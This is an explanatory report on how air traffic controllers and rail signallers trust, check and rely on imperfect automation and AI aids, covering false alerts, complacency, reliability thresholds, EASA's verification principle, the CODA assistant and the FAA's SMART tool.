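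In a questionnaire, the signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Overall trust was neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted it. Yet the signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observations. Earlier research by the same group had found that signallers rarely switched it off except in extreme disruption. They seem to have trusted ARS in normal running and taken over during disruption. The drawback is that ARS gives signallers the least help during disruption, when they have the most work.

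Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least on the same workstations. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated its feedback and predictability higher and trusted it more overall. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical systems than the reliability and competence that laboratory studies emphasise.

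That conclusion probably goes too far. The signallers largely agreed about when ARS was competent, so its competence could not explain why their behaviour differed. They might all have stopped using it if it had been bad in normal running too. The groups were also small, with eight low interveners and five high ones. Comparing 19 statements across three activities means 57 tests, and about three would appear significant by chance. The study found nine, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to say which.

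It is also unclear whether more understanding makes people safer. Signallers who found ARS easy to understand spent more time on things other than signalling, and the researchers mention complacency as a possible result. The questionnaire recorded how well signallers thought they understood ARS but didn't test their understanding. Almost all the observations were made when operations were running smoothly or had minor problems, so they show little about how people behave when the automation performs poorly. Mistakes are also less serious than in air traffic control. A poor decision by ARS mostly causes delay, because a separate system, the interlocking, prevents conflicting routes.

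### Learning the contours of an AI tool

ARS had been in use for decades, and signallers had years to learn how it behaved, but developers may retrain an AI tool every few months. The tools in Procter and Rouncefield's study only flagged conflicts and predicted paths, so nobody yet knows how controllers would decide when to trust an AI agent that proposes or issues clearances.

Controllers may not use a tool for long enough to learn its weaknesses. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation. If a tool has a weakness that appears once in every 70 hours of controlling, a controller who works the minimum will meet it about once in five months. Ten such controllers who share what they notice will meet it about twice a month between them. If the developers retrain the tool every month, most of these controllers will never see the weakness in the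 version they are using, and the group will have only two cases from which to recognise a pattern. Most controllers work more than the minimum, but a serious weakness could also be much rarer.

An update can make a controller's understanding of the tool wrong as well as incomplete. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for changes in a model's reasoning that its users can't follow. Updates can substantially reduce how well the person and the AI perform together until the person relearns what to expect, which can take longer if they don't understand what changed. The problem is worst for people who knew the old version well and were confident in it. In air traffic control, these would be the experienced controllers whose tips the rest of the watch follows.

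Users may not notice when an update makes an AI worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people often keep trusting an AI after such an update. It also cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure. Such a notice would warn controllers that their understanding of when the tool is reliable may be out of date, but it wouldn't tell them which parts are wrong.

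Developers could instead try to preserve the parts of the map that controllers depend on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines an update as compatible with a user's mental model if, for every case x,

[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

Here m(x) means that the user trusts the AI in case x, h₁ and h₂ are the recommendations of the old and new versions, and A means that a recommendation is right. The new version must be right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right. New errors are acceptable in cases where the user didn't trust the AI.

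A retrained detector that misses ten conflicts the old version caught is compatible only if controllers already distrusted the tool in all ten cases. To apply the test, developers would have to know the controllers' contours as well as the tool's errors. Those contours differ between people, and Procter and Rouncefield found that different watches use the same tool differently. An update that is compatible for one watch could therefore dangerously surprise another. The definition also doesn't account for wasted effort, because controllers may keep checking a kind of case that the new version handles well.

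Errors without a recognisable pattern are even harder to handle, because experience can teach controllers how often the tool fails but not when, so they gain little by choosing which outputs to check. An AI's errors may also follow a pattern that people can't see, such as occurring at a particular combination of speed, level and wind that looks ordinary on the radar. A monitor might detect such a combination and mark the output as doubtful, so controllers would not have to recognise every unreliable case themselves.

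Procter and Rouncefield suggest that controllers will need training in an agent's strengths and weaknesses, and displays that help them adjust their trust as they work, so that controllers don't have to do all of the adapting. They also recommend continuous monitoring after an agent goes into service. These proposals are reasonable, but they have not tested them. For now, the evidence suggests that controllers can learn where a tool is reliable if it changes slowly and fails in recognisable situations. A provider that wants controllers to check an AI selectively has good reason to limit how often it updates the AI, and to show them examples of new errors before each version goes live.

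### Whether reliability is enough

A conflict detector that found every conflict could still be hard to work with if, for example, it interrupted the controller during every clearance. In a 2021 paper, Erin Chiou and John D. Lee (of Lee and See) argued for a relational view, in which trust develops through repeated interaction and depends on how each side responds to the other. On this view, it isn't enough to make a tool reliable and tell people how reliable it is.

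The National Academies report, which adopts much of this argument, notes that experiments disagree about whether calibrated trust improves performance. One explanation is that a person and an AI may find the same cases hard. Suppose a controller and a tool each miss 10 conflicts in 1,000. If both miss the same 10, knowing exactly when to doubt the tool doesn't help, because the controller won't find those conflicts by eye either. If they miss different ones, knowing when to check could prevent most of the misses.

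Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee have tried to make the relational view measurable. They use "responsivity" for a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. Their draft criteria include noticing when a person has missed a signal, making clear who is doing which task, and putting shared goals before one person's goals. An air traffic control assistant that met the last criterion might object to a shortcut that suited the controller but broke an agreement with the next sector. The criteria began as a list of 15 items from the project's own experts. A literature search supported them, but Chiou and Lee accept that the criteria still need to be tested with people.

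Some of the field evidence fits this view. UK controllers notice how busy their colleagues are and adapt, and much of their trust in one another comes from working together. The rail study linked fewer interventions to feedback and predictability, though ARS gave little notice of what it would do. Good advice alone doesn't ensure acceptance. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) reports that controllers rejected 25% of disguised replays of their own solutions, which may reflect a bias against automation or their own inconsistency.

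Other evidence suggests that people can work with a tool that isn't responsive. Signallers used ARS for years although it did not adapt to them, and controllers have learned to work around the spurious alerts of their conflict detectors. Both groups could adapt because the automation behaved in much the same way each time. Neither field study compared a responsive tool with an equally reliable unresponsive one, so the studies can't show how much responsivity would add.

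Responsivity could even make contours harder to learn. If an assistant adapts to each controller's preferences, a colleague's tip may describe behaviour the listener will never see, and a controller who takes over mid-shift may find the tool set up for someone else. Designers could avoid much of this by letting the timing and presentation of help adapt while keeping conflict detection the same for everyone. The CODA assistant of Veyrié and colleagues takes a similar approach, adapting the timing of its help but leaving separation to the controller. Its display also shows what it proposes to do and whether the controller or the assistant is responsible for each task.

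## What happens when an aid is sometimes wrong

UK controllers and railway signallers had years to get used to tools that make mistakes. Researchers have also studied such tools in experiments, where they can make an aid fail at a chosen moment and compare people with and without it. Gegoff and colleagues define misuse as accepting an aid's wrong advice and disuse as rejecting its right advice. For example, it is misuse when a tool misses a conflict and the controller, seeing no alert, leaves the two aircraft alone, and disuse when the controller dismisses a true alert. Warning controllers that a tool makes mistakes may reduce misuse but increase disuse.

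### Early experiments with controllers

The classic experiments date from the 2000s, when planners expected pilots to take over some decisions from controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts in simulated traffic where pilots made some of these decisions. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one conflict better without it. This shows that an aid can do harm, but one conflict is too few to estimate how often it does.

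In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect, and they felt more confident about working without it.

Controllers who do worse with an unreliable aid than with a reliable one may still do as well as, or better than, they would with none. The same two researchers published an experiment with certified controllers in 2010. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated effect sizes from it in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When the aid missed a third of conflicts but gave no false alerts, controllers did about as well as they did alone (an effect size of 0.07). When it caught every conflict but a quarter of its alerts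 were false, they did better than alone (0.49).

Averages like these can hide the kind of harm that Metzger and Parasuraman found. If an aid helps a controller solve nine conflicts sooner but makes them overlook the tenth, the average may improve even though the sector has become more dangerous.

### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 16 studies of imperfect aids and estimated that an aid is likely to be worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the threshold as 70 to 75%.

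According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon based their figure only on studies in which people could see the raw data for themselves and knew that the aid could fail. These studies gave 35 comparisons between working with an aid and working without one. Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because one level of reliability was significantly better or worse than another. The straight line that Wickens and Dixon fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

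The line averages over very different situations. Some participants were pilots, but many were students, and their tasks included flying a simulated aircraft and searching luggage scans for weapons. Some studies measured errors and others measured speed. The line also treats a missed event and a false alert as equally bad.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes instead of scores, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero effect at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much an aid helped or hurt. All the negative effects came from two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their co-workers that used similar tasks, so without those studies the data would contain no crossing point.

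Even a precise threshold would only mark the point at which an aid stops being useful on average. It would not be a safety target for air traffic control, because it doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable. In a sector with ten conflicts an hour, a detector that caught 70% of them would miss three every hour.

The threshold must also depend on how well people do without the aid. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers perform so well that even an aid with 80% or 90% reliability might make them worse. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that gave 70 adults an aid for finding naval mines in sonar images. The aid was right 83% of the time. After some practice, the participants were right 84% of the time on their own. With the aid they scored 81% or 82%, depending on how many false alarms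 it gave. The differences are small, but an aid well above the 70% threshold did not help people who were already as accurate as it was.

### Base rates and false alerts

A tool's reliability also depends heavily on what counts as a correct answer, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. It detects 95% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs. On average, this gives:

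| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |

The controller sees about 10 true alerts and 20 false ones. Only 32% of the alerts are real, although the tool is correct for 98% of all pairs. A tool that never gave an alert would be correct for 99% of them.

The share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is

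pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of pairs in conflict, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alert rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase this share only from 32% to 34%. Halving the false-alert rate to 1% would increase it to 49%.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on the traffic. If only 2 of the 1,000 pairs are in conflict, just 9% of the alerts are real, even though the tool is just as accurate. When a planner resolves more conflicts early, fewer remain to trigger alerts, so each alert the tactical controller sees is less likely to be real.

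Applying experimental results directly to a control room is risky because the share of an aid's alarms that are real depends on how common its targets are. In the mine experiment, half of the images contained a mine. The version of the aid with more false alarms found 90% of the mines and wrongly marked 24% of the empty images, so 79% of its alarms were real. If only 10 images in 1,000 had contained a mine, the same aid would have found nine and given about 238 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would have been real.

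Rein and colleagues found a similar gap in a real tool, the US conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead. Engineers tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington en route centre. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers resolve them, so the engineers shifted flights in time to create more. They examined about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other.

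The best version of the probe judged 96% of these pairs correctly. But many were pairs that no controller would worry about, such as two aircraft 24 miles apart. When Rein and colleagues gave the probe no credit for not issuing alerts about harmless pairs, its reliability fell to 19%. Its reliability was thus far above or far below the 70% threshold, depending on how it was counted. Controllers might find the ratio of false to true alerts more useful, which improvements to the software had reduced from about 9:1 to 4:1.

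A later simulation suggests that controllers can benefit from a probe with many false alerts. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), eight controllers managed a busy sector in 12 sessions. A technical problem made the probe less reliable than planned. It still improved performance when its alerts appeared on the main radar display, but controllers ignored it when the alerts appeared only on the planner's display. Red alerts marked predicted losses of separation, while yellow alerts marked aircraft that might come too close if they strayed from their expected paths. The controllers found the many yellow alerts a nuisance but still wanted some information about near-conflicts. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only eight controllers took part.

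### The cry wolf effect

If most alerts are false, controllers may start to ignore the true ones or respond to them late. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect, and some accident investigations have named it a partial cause of collisions between aircraft.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in real US traffic by analysing radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 short-term conflict alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If controllers were learning to ignore alerts, those at the centres with the highest share of false alerts should have missed more true alerts or responded more slowly.

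The researchers found no sign of this. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but they were no slower to respond, and there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. In many cases controllers had already changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. A conference paper from the same project, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five centres and reports no link between false alerts and losses of separation.

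The study is good evidence about experienced controllers using a familiar warning system, though five centres are too few to rule out a small effect. It is much weaker evidence about an AI tool that would replace a controller's own search for conflicts, because these controllers were watching the traffic and often knew about a conflict before the system alerted them. The alert then only confirmed what they had seen. A controller who had stopped looking for conflicts would have to judge every alert from scratch, and might be more tempted to dismiss it.

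A lack of response to an alert does not prove disuse. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a US study of en route centres, approach control and towers, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. But many of the alerts were very brief, and a controller may do nothing because the alert is false or because the pilot is already following a new clearance. To measure disuse, researchers have to count only true alerts that still needed a response.

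Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, wrote that there were many anecdotes about high rates of nuisance (unhelpful) alerts but few formal studies. They warned that such alerts distract controllers and can make them less sensitive to later ones.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, warns that controllers may start to ignore alerts if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as the system's other alarms.

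### Missed conflicts and false alerts

Researchers who study alerts use "compliance" to mean acting when an alert appears, and use "reliance" in the narrower sense of assuming that all is well when none does. False alerts should mainly reduce compliance, and missed conflicts should mainly reduce reliance. A controller who has learned that a tool misses conflicts will spend more time searching for them, which leaves less time for other work.

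Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths, controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with it less. They may have waited for the system to find such conflicts and then needed time to check whether the alert was right.

The results differ on which kind of error does more harm. The table shows effect sizes that Rein and colleagues calculated from the 2010 controller experiment and from one of the two studies with negative effects, in which students did several tasks during a simulated flight. A positive number means people did better with the aid than without it. The student study has two results for each kind of error.

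| Participants | The aid's errors | Reliability | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Missed 33% of conflicts, no false alerts | 67% | 0.07 |
| Controllers | Missed none, 25% of alerts false | 75% | 0.49 |
| Students | Missed 80% of events, no false alerts | 60% | −1.01 and 0.37 |
| Students | Missed none, 44% of alerts false | 60% | −2.23 and −2.37 |

False alerts did far more damage than misses among the students, but the controllers did better with the aid that gave false alerts. The controller comparison is not entirely fair, because that aid was also more reliable overall. But Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) also found misses slightly worse, though the difference was only marginally significant.

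The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. For the students, the aid supported a secondary task, so each false alert interrupted something more important. For the controllers, detecting conflicts was the main task, and they could judge a false alert without leaving that task. If so, a tactical controller might tolerate false alerts fairly well in normal traffic but find them much more harmful during an emergency, though no study here tests that directly.

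The student results are also a good reason not to judge an aid by its reliability alone. All four came from aids that were right 60% of the time, yet the effects ranged from a moderate benefit to a very large detriment.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an aid too little because it is usually right. When the aid does fail, complacent users are less likely to notice or slower to react. This matters more when the aid does more of the work.

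In an experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with one of four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used more of it detected fewer impending collisions. Sethumadhavan concluded that full automation tends to leave controllers out of decision-making, which makes it hard for them to take back control.

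*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that an aid that is sometimes wrong can slow people down. The experiment tested 204 students in a simulated sector with about eight aircraft at a time. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the students had to decide whether the aircraft would come too close. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and failed on the same six.

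Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than students with the simpler automation, an effect size of 0.46. The share of these conflicts that students caught did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the delay may have had a different cause. Students with the simpler automation also intervened more often when there was no conflict, so they may just have been quicker to act on any doubtful pair of aircraft.

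Every three minutes, the students rated their trust, workload and fatigue on a scale from 1 to 10. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict that the automation then missed. This doesn't fit the idea that too much trust simply causes complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this trust reflected a better understanding of when the automation would fail. But an earlier study by the same group found that rising trust made people slower, so the relationship is unsettled. A one-point rise in workload made students 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. That suggests overload rather than complacency, which usually comes from having too little to do.

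For *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, published in May 2026, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues recruited 20 professional controllers in Toulouse. The controllers managed a busy simulated sector with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. They worked for eight minutes with extra automation, eight without it, and eight with a faulty version. One of the tools made small changes to aircraft speeds to resolve conflicts, and marked the aircraft it was dealing with. The faulty version marked some conflicts as managed without solving them. This kind of miss is particularly dangerous because the display gives the controller a reason to stop watching those aircraft.

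Even so, neither the controllers' ratings of their own performance nor those of expert observers changed significantly between phases. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers did not report how many of the unsolved conflicts the controllers caught, and eight minutes is too short for anyone to become complacent. All the controllers also went through the phases in the same order, so practice may have offset some of the harm. The study's ethics approval dates from 2017, so the experiment may be considerably older than the paper.

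The researchers' combined performance measure also has a problem because it divides the expert's rating by the controller's self-rating. If an expert gives two equally fast controllers a 4, the one who rates themselves 2 gets twice the score of the one who rates themselves 4.

All of these experiments used aids that failed far more often than a dependable tool should, partly because rare failures are hard to study. If a tool misses one conflict in 1,000, researchers might have to simulate 100 hours of traffic to see one natural failure. They can insert failures instead, but a controller who sees two in an afternoon no longer feels that the tool almost never fails. The complacency that a very reliable AI tool would cause is therefore the hardest kind to measure.

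### Reliability and task difficulty

People have more reason to use an aid when a task is hard, but the aid's mistakes may also be more harmful on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having students decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Half the shapes were easy to classify and half were hard. Each of the 36 students did 400 trials with an aid that was right 82% of the time, 400 with one that was right 50% of the time, and 400 with no aid. Each aid had its own cartoon figure, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

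The more reliable aid raised accuracy on hard shapes by only one or two percentage points and did not help with easy ones. Students made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right (effect size 1.31). With the 50% aid, this difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as complacency, since students seem to have looked less carefully at the shape when the aid was usually right.

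The analysis probably understates the effect because it excludes four students who may have been the most complacent. When the reliable aid misled them on hard shapes, these students were wrong more than half the time, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't paying attention to the task.

With two possible answers, the 50% aid was no better than tossing a coin, and it was far below the supposed 70% threshold. The students were not significantly less accurate with it than without it, but they were slower, which suggests that even advice they had learned to disregard took time to process.

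In a second experiment, another 36 students completed trials with each of the two aids and with no aid, in random order. The reliable aid still improved accuracy on hard shapes compared with no aid (effect size 0.63), but made no significant difference on easy ones. This time, wrong advice reduced accuracy on hard shapes whichever aid gave it. The researchers suggest that the students could no longer keep track of how reliable each aid was, so they tried to judge each piece of advice separately. A controller whose screen combines alerts from several tools might have the same difficulty.

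Looking at a shape on a screen for up to two seconds is very different from managing a sector full of traffic, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to air traffic control. The pattern is still a concern because a tool is most likely to be wrong about the conflicts controllers would most like help with, such as those involving climbs in bad weather.

### When checking less is reasonable

Not everyone thinks it is a mistake to check a reliable aid less. Gegoff and colleagues describe models of attention in which people look at a source more often when it is likely to provide important information, and less often when looking takes more effort. On this view, it is sensible to check an aid less if it has a good record.

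Controllers can save a lot of time by not checking every output of a reliable tool. If each check takes five seconds and the tool is wrong once in 10 outputs, a controller finds an error for every 50 seconds of checking. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, finding each error takes about 83 minutes, which the controller could spend on other aircraft. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people took an average of 17.2 seconds to make a correct decision with an aid that was right 65% of the time, and 14.3 seconds with one that was right 90% of the time. They also caught fewer of the better aid's errors when they had the most detailed explanations.

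Misuse can be part of the best strategy. Suppose a person chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time, and their aid is right 95% of the time and makes unrelated errors. The two will disagree in 23% of cases, and the aid will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the person cannot look more closely, their best strategy is to always follow the aid. They would then accept all its wrong advice, and an experimenter who measured only misuse would give them the worst possible score.

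This argument is convincing as a criticism of how researchers measure complacency. To show that people check too little, a study has to compare how much they check with the best level given the tool's reliability, the effort of a check and the harm from an error. Gegoff, Griffiths and Zhang and their co-workers measured decisions and response times, not where people looked, so their results can't show whether anyone checked too little. The effect on the total number of errors is a separate question because a better tool also gives people fewer errors to catch.

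The argument is less convincing as a reason for controllers to check less. A rare error can kill people, which may justify even 83 minutes of checking if the controller has the time. Controllers also have to know how reliable the tool is in the current situation, and they can learn little about this from missed conflicts. A controller who has seen no errors for a month may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't need checking.

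## Which checks a controller can safely drop

Checking a very reliable tool less often can be a sensible use of a controller's time, but it lets more of the tool's errors through. To decide whether controllers can drop a check, an air navigation provider has to estimate how many errors would then go uncaught and what harm each could cause.

### Errors that nobody catches

The rate of uncaught errors is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the controller misses:

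u = e(1 − c)

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong outputs that the controller catches. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the controller catches 90% of its errors. Then one output in 10,000 is an error that the controller misses. The table compares this tool with one that is wrong a tenth as often. All figures are illustrative.

| Wrong outputs | Errors the controller catches | Uncaught errors |
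|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 1 in 10,000 |

The better tool cuts uncaught errors tenfold only if the controller keeps checking as well as before. If the controller becomes complacent and catches only 20% of the tool's errors, uncaught errors fall by just a fifth. If the controller stops checking, there are as many uncaught errors as with the worse tool.

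A provider can therefore drop a check without increasing uncaught errors if the tool's error rate falls by a factor of at least 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of errors the check catches. The error rate must halve before the provider can drop a check that catches half of all errors, and must fall to a hundredth of its original level before the provider can drop one that catches 99%. The checks that catch the smallest share of errors are the easiest to drop, but the provider has to measure c to identify them.

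Whether an uncaught error rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable depends partly on the number of outputs. At 200 outputs an hour, one sector would have an uncaught error about every 50 hours, and 50 such sectors would together have about one every hour.

The sum also gives every error equal weight. Suppose nine in ten of a tool's errors are late reminders and the rest are hidden conflicts. A controller who catches every late reminder but no hidden conflicts catches 90% of the errors, yet every error missed is dangerous. Another controller could also catch 90% but miss only late reminders. Both have the same value of c, so a provider needs a separate value for each kind of error.

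The controller also needs enough time to correct an error after catching it. If a third of the catches in the first row of the table come too late, the controller stops only 60% of the errors, and the rate of uncorrected errors rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000.

Checking can also introduce errors, since a controller may replace a correct output with a wrong one. In the third row of the table, the checks remove two errors per 100,000 outputs. If the controller wrongly overrules the tool more than twice per 100,000 outputs, the checks add more errors than they remove. In the first row, the checks remove 90 errors per 100,000 outputs, so the controller would have to wrongly overrule the tool more than 90 times for that to happen.

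### EASA's verification principle

The sum fits EASA's principle for AI-based tools in approved organisations, set out in its September 2026 paper. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it needs qualification if people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without that verification.

Full, independent verification brings c, the share of the tool's errors that are caught, close to 1, so even a poor tool leaves few uncaught errors. Without verification, c is zero and the uncaught error rate equals the tool's own error rate, so all the evidence of safety has to come from the tool.

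It is hard to verify outputs both fully and independently in a control room. A controller who checks only the 20 most doubtful outputs in 100 has not verified them fully and is relying on the other 80. Under EASA's wording, a partial check does not count, however well the controller chooses which outputs to check. It is also easy to run a check that isn't independent, for example by comparing a conflict detector with a second tool that uses the same trajectory predictor.

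The principle does not specify which checks controllers may skip. EASA distinguishes tools that, for example, find patterns in large data sets from AI-based systems that support operations. A conflict detector on a controller's screen seems closer to the second group. But the same paper says more generally that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance, and that reasoning applies to any AI output a controller uses.

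A provider can also mistakenly rely on checks that controllers have stopped making. Suppose it introduces a tool with little evidence of reliability because controllers will verify everything the tool produces. After six uneventful months, they verify only half. The software and procedures haven't changed, but the reason for accepting the tool no longer holds. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For a tool like this, the provider would also have to keep measuring how often controllers check its output.

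### How CODA divides the work

The designers of CODA, the European assistant that adapts to a controller's workload, started by choosing tasks in which an error would do little damage. Veyrié and colleagues allow the assistant to support a task only if it meets five conditions:

- It does not create, change or replace a clearance that affects separation or is otherwise critical to safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on the separation minima.
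- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
- Nothing in the traffic, the coordination with other sectors or the radio communication makes it unclear who should be doing what.

These conditions cover severity and time to recover, which the uncaught-error rate leaves out. Tasks that can qualify include changing an aircraft's transponder code, assigning a standard arrival route and preparing a handover to the next sector.

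Whether a task qualifies depends on its purpose as well as its type. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but the same change is left to the controller if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. A direct route that shortens a flight may qualify if it causes no conflict, but never if it resolves one. The assistant also may not take over conflict detection or any task for a flight in a known or suspected conflict.

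The table applies similar reasoning to four kinds of output in a sector with 20 aircraft. The judgements are illustrative and do not come from the CODA project.

| Output | Full check | Result of an uncaught error | Case for dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to prepare a handover | Look at one aircraft | A late or unnecessary call | Good, if the controller would soon notice the mistake anyway |
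| Conflict alert | Compare two aircraft | An unnecessary clearance | Weak, because the check takes only seconds |
| Suggested turn | Compare the new path with 19 other aircraft | A new conflict, perhaps within minutes | Weak without strong evidence about the tool |
| Empty conflict list | Compare 190 pairs | A loss of separation with no warning | Weakest, although dropping this check would save the most time |

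The safest checks to drop also take the least time. A controller who no longer verifies handover reminders saves a few seconds on each aircraft. To save much more, the controller would have to stop searching for conflicts, and that requires far better evidence that the AI is dependable.

### CODA's three modes

CODA has three modes, which differ mainly in what happens if the controller does not respond.

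| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors the situation and informs the controller | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task and asks for confirmation | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes over a task, notifies the controller and allows a veto | CODA goes ahead |

"Takes over" here means only that the task moves to CODA's side of the prototype's display, with a short explanation and a way for the controller to take it back. This does not authorise the assistant to issue separation clearances or give pilots arbitrary instructions.

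Three indices decide the mode. One measures how much traffic there is and how complex it is, and another measures the load of routine tasks. The third estimates how much support the controller needs, using signs of stress, fatigue or low vigilance from sensors that may record brain activity, heart activity or eye movements. Each index has a current and a predicted level, scored 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. CODA combines the two levels in a weighted average:

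S = w₁ × current level + w₂ × predicted level

The weights add up to 1, so with equal weights, traffic that is medium now but likely to become high scores 2.5. CODA takes the highest of the three scores and moves to a more active mode if that score stays above a threshold for long enough. The threshold for moving back is lower, so the assistant doesn't keep switching between modes. Veyrié and colleagues do not give values for the weights or thresholds.

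Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. Without one, CODA can only recommend. But because the formula uses the highest score, heavy traffic alone could start Proactive-Strong even if the sensors reliably showed a fresh and alert controller. In the researchers' example, all three indices indicate a need for help. A provider would need to decide which of these rules it wanted before using the system.

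Proactive-Strong makes the veto hardest to use when the assistant is most active, because the high demand that starts the mode also leaves the controller less time to read notifications. If issuing a clearance and hearing the readback takes 15 seconds, a five-second veto period can begin and end while the controller is on the radio. For these actions, c could then be close to zero. It would be safer to delegate only tasks that would be acceptable without a veto, and to treat the veto as extra protection.

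### The limits controllers set

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, helped shape CODA in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. Students also took part in the first two. At the last workshop, controllers called the five-second veto "much too short". They said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it.

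The controllers asked for about five or six minutes' notice of a mode change, because it could affect plans they were already making. They said that three minutes' notice became uncomfortable. They also suggested putting a symbol next to anything on the radar display that CODA had changed. A controller could then inspect the assistant's work during a quiet moment, instead of checking every action as it happened.

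They said, "You don't want to lose time by checking." But before trusting the assistant, they wanted training and a demonstration during five to ten minutes of heavy traffic. They also recommended using it in moderation so that controllers would keep their skills.

Most of these specific limits came from the final workshop, which only two controllers attended. Their figures are useful starting points for a design, but another pair might have chosen different ones. The participants were also instructors who had agreed to work on an AI project, and Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually open to automation.

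The workshops did not measure whether CODA saves time or how often controllers catch its mistakes. Veyrié and colleagues report no simulation results of their own and cite a companion paper by Bonelli and colleagues (2025) for a preliminary evaluation with users. They still list controlled tests of workload, situation awareness, trust and operational performance as future work. The case for CODA therefore rests more on its cautious choice of tasks than on evidence of its performance.

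### SMART, the FAA's traffic-flow tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has gone much further with its AI system for managing congestion, which is also not used to keep aircraft separated. It began using the system, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and announced the nationwide extension on 10 November.

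SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will develop. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, the system also analyses airline schedules and airport capacity. It predicts traffic flows and potential "conflicts", which here probably means too many flights competing for the same airspace or runway. The FAA planned to use it first to reschedule flights after bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and routes before take-off.

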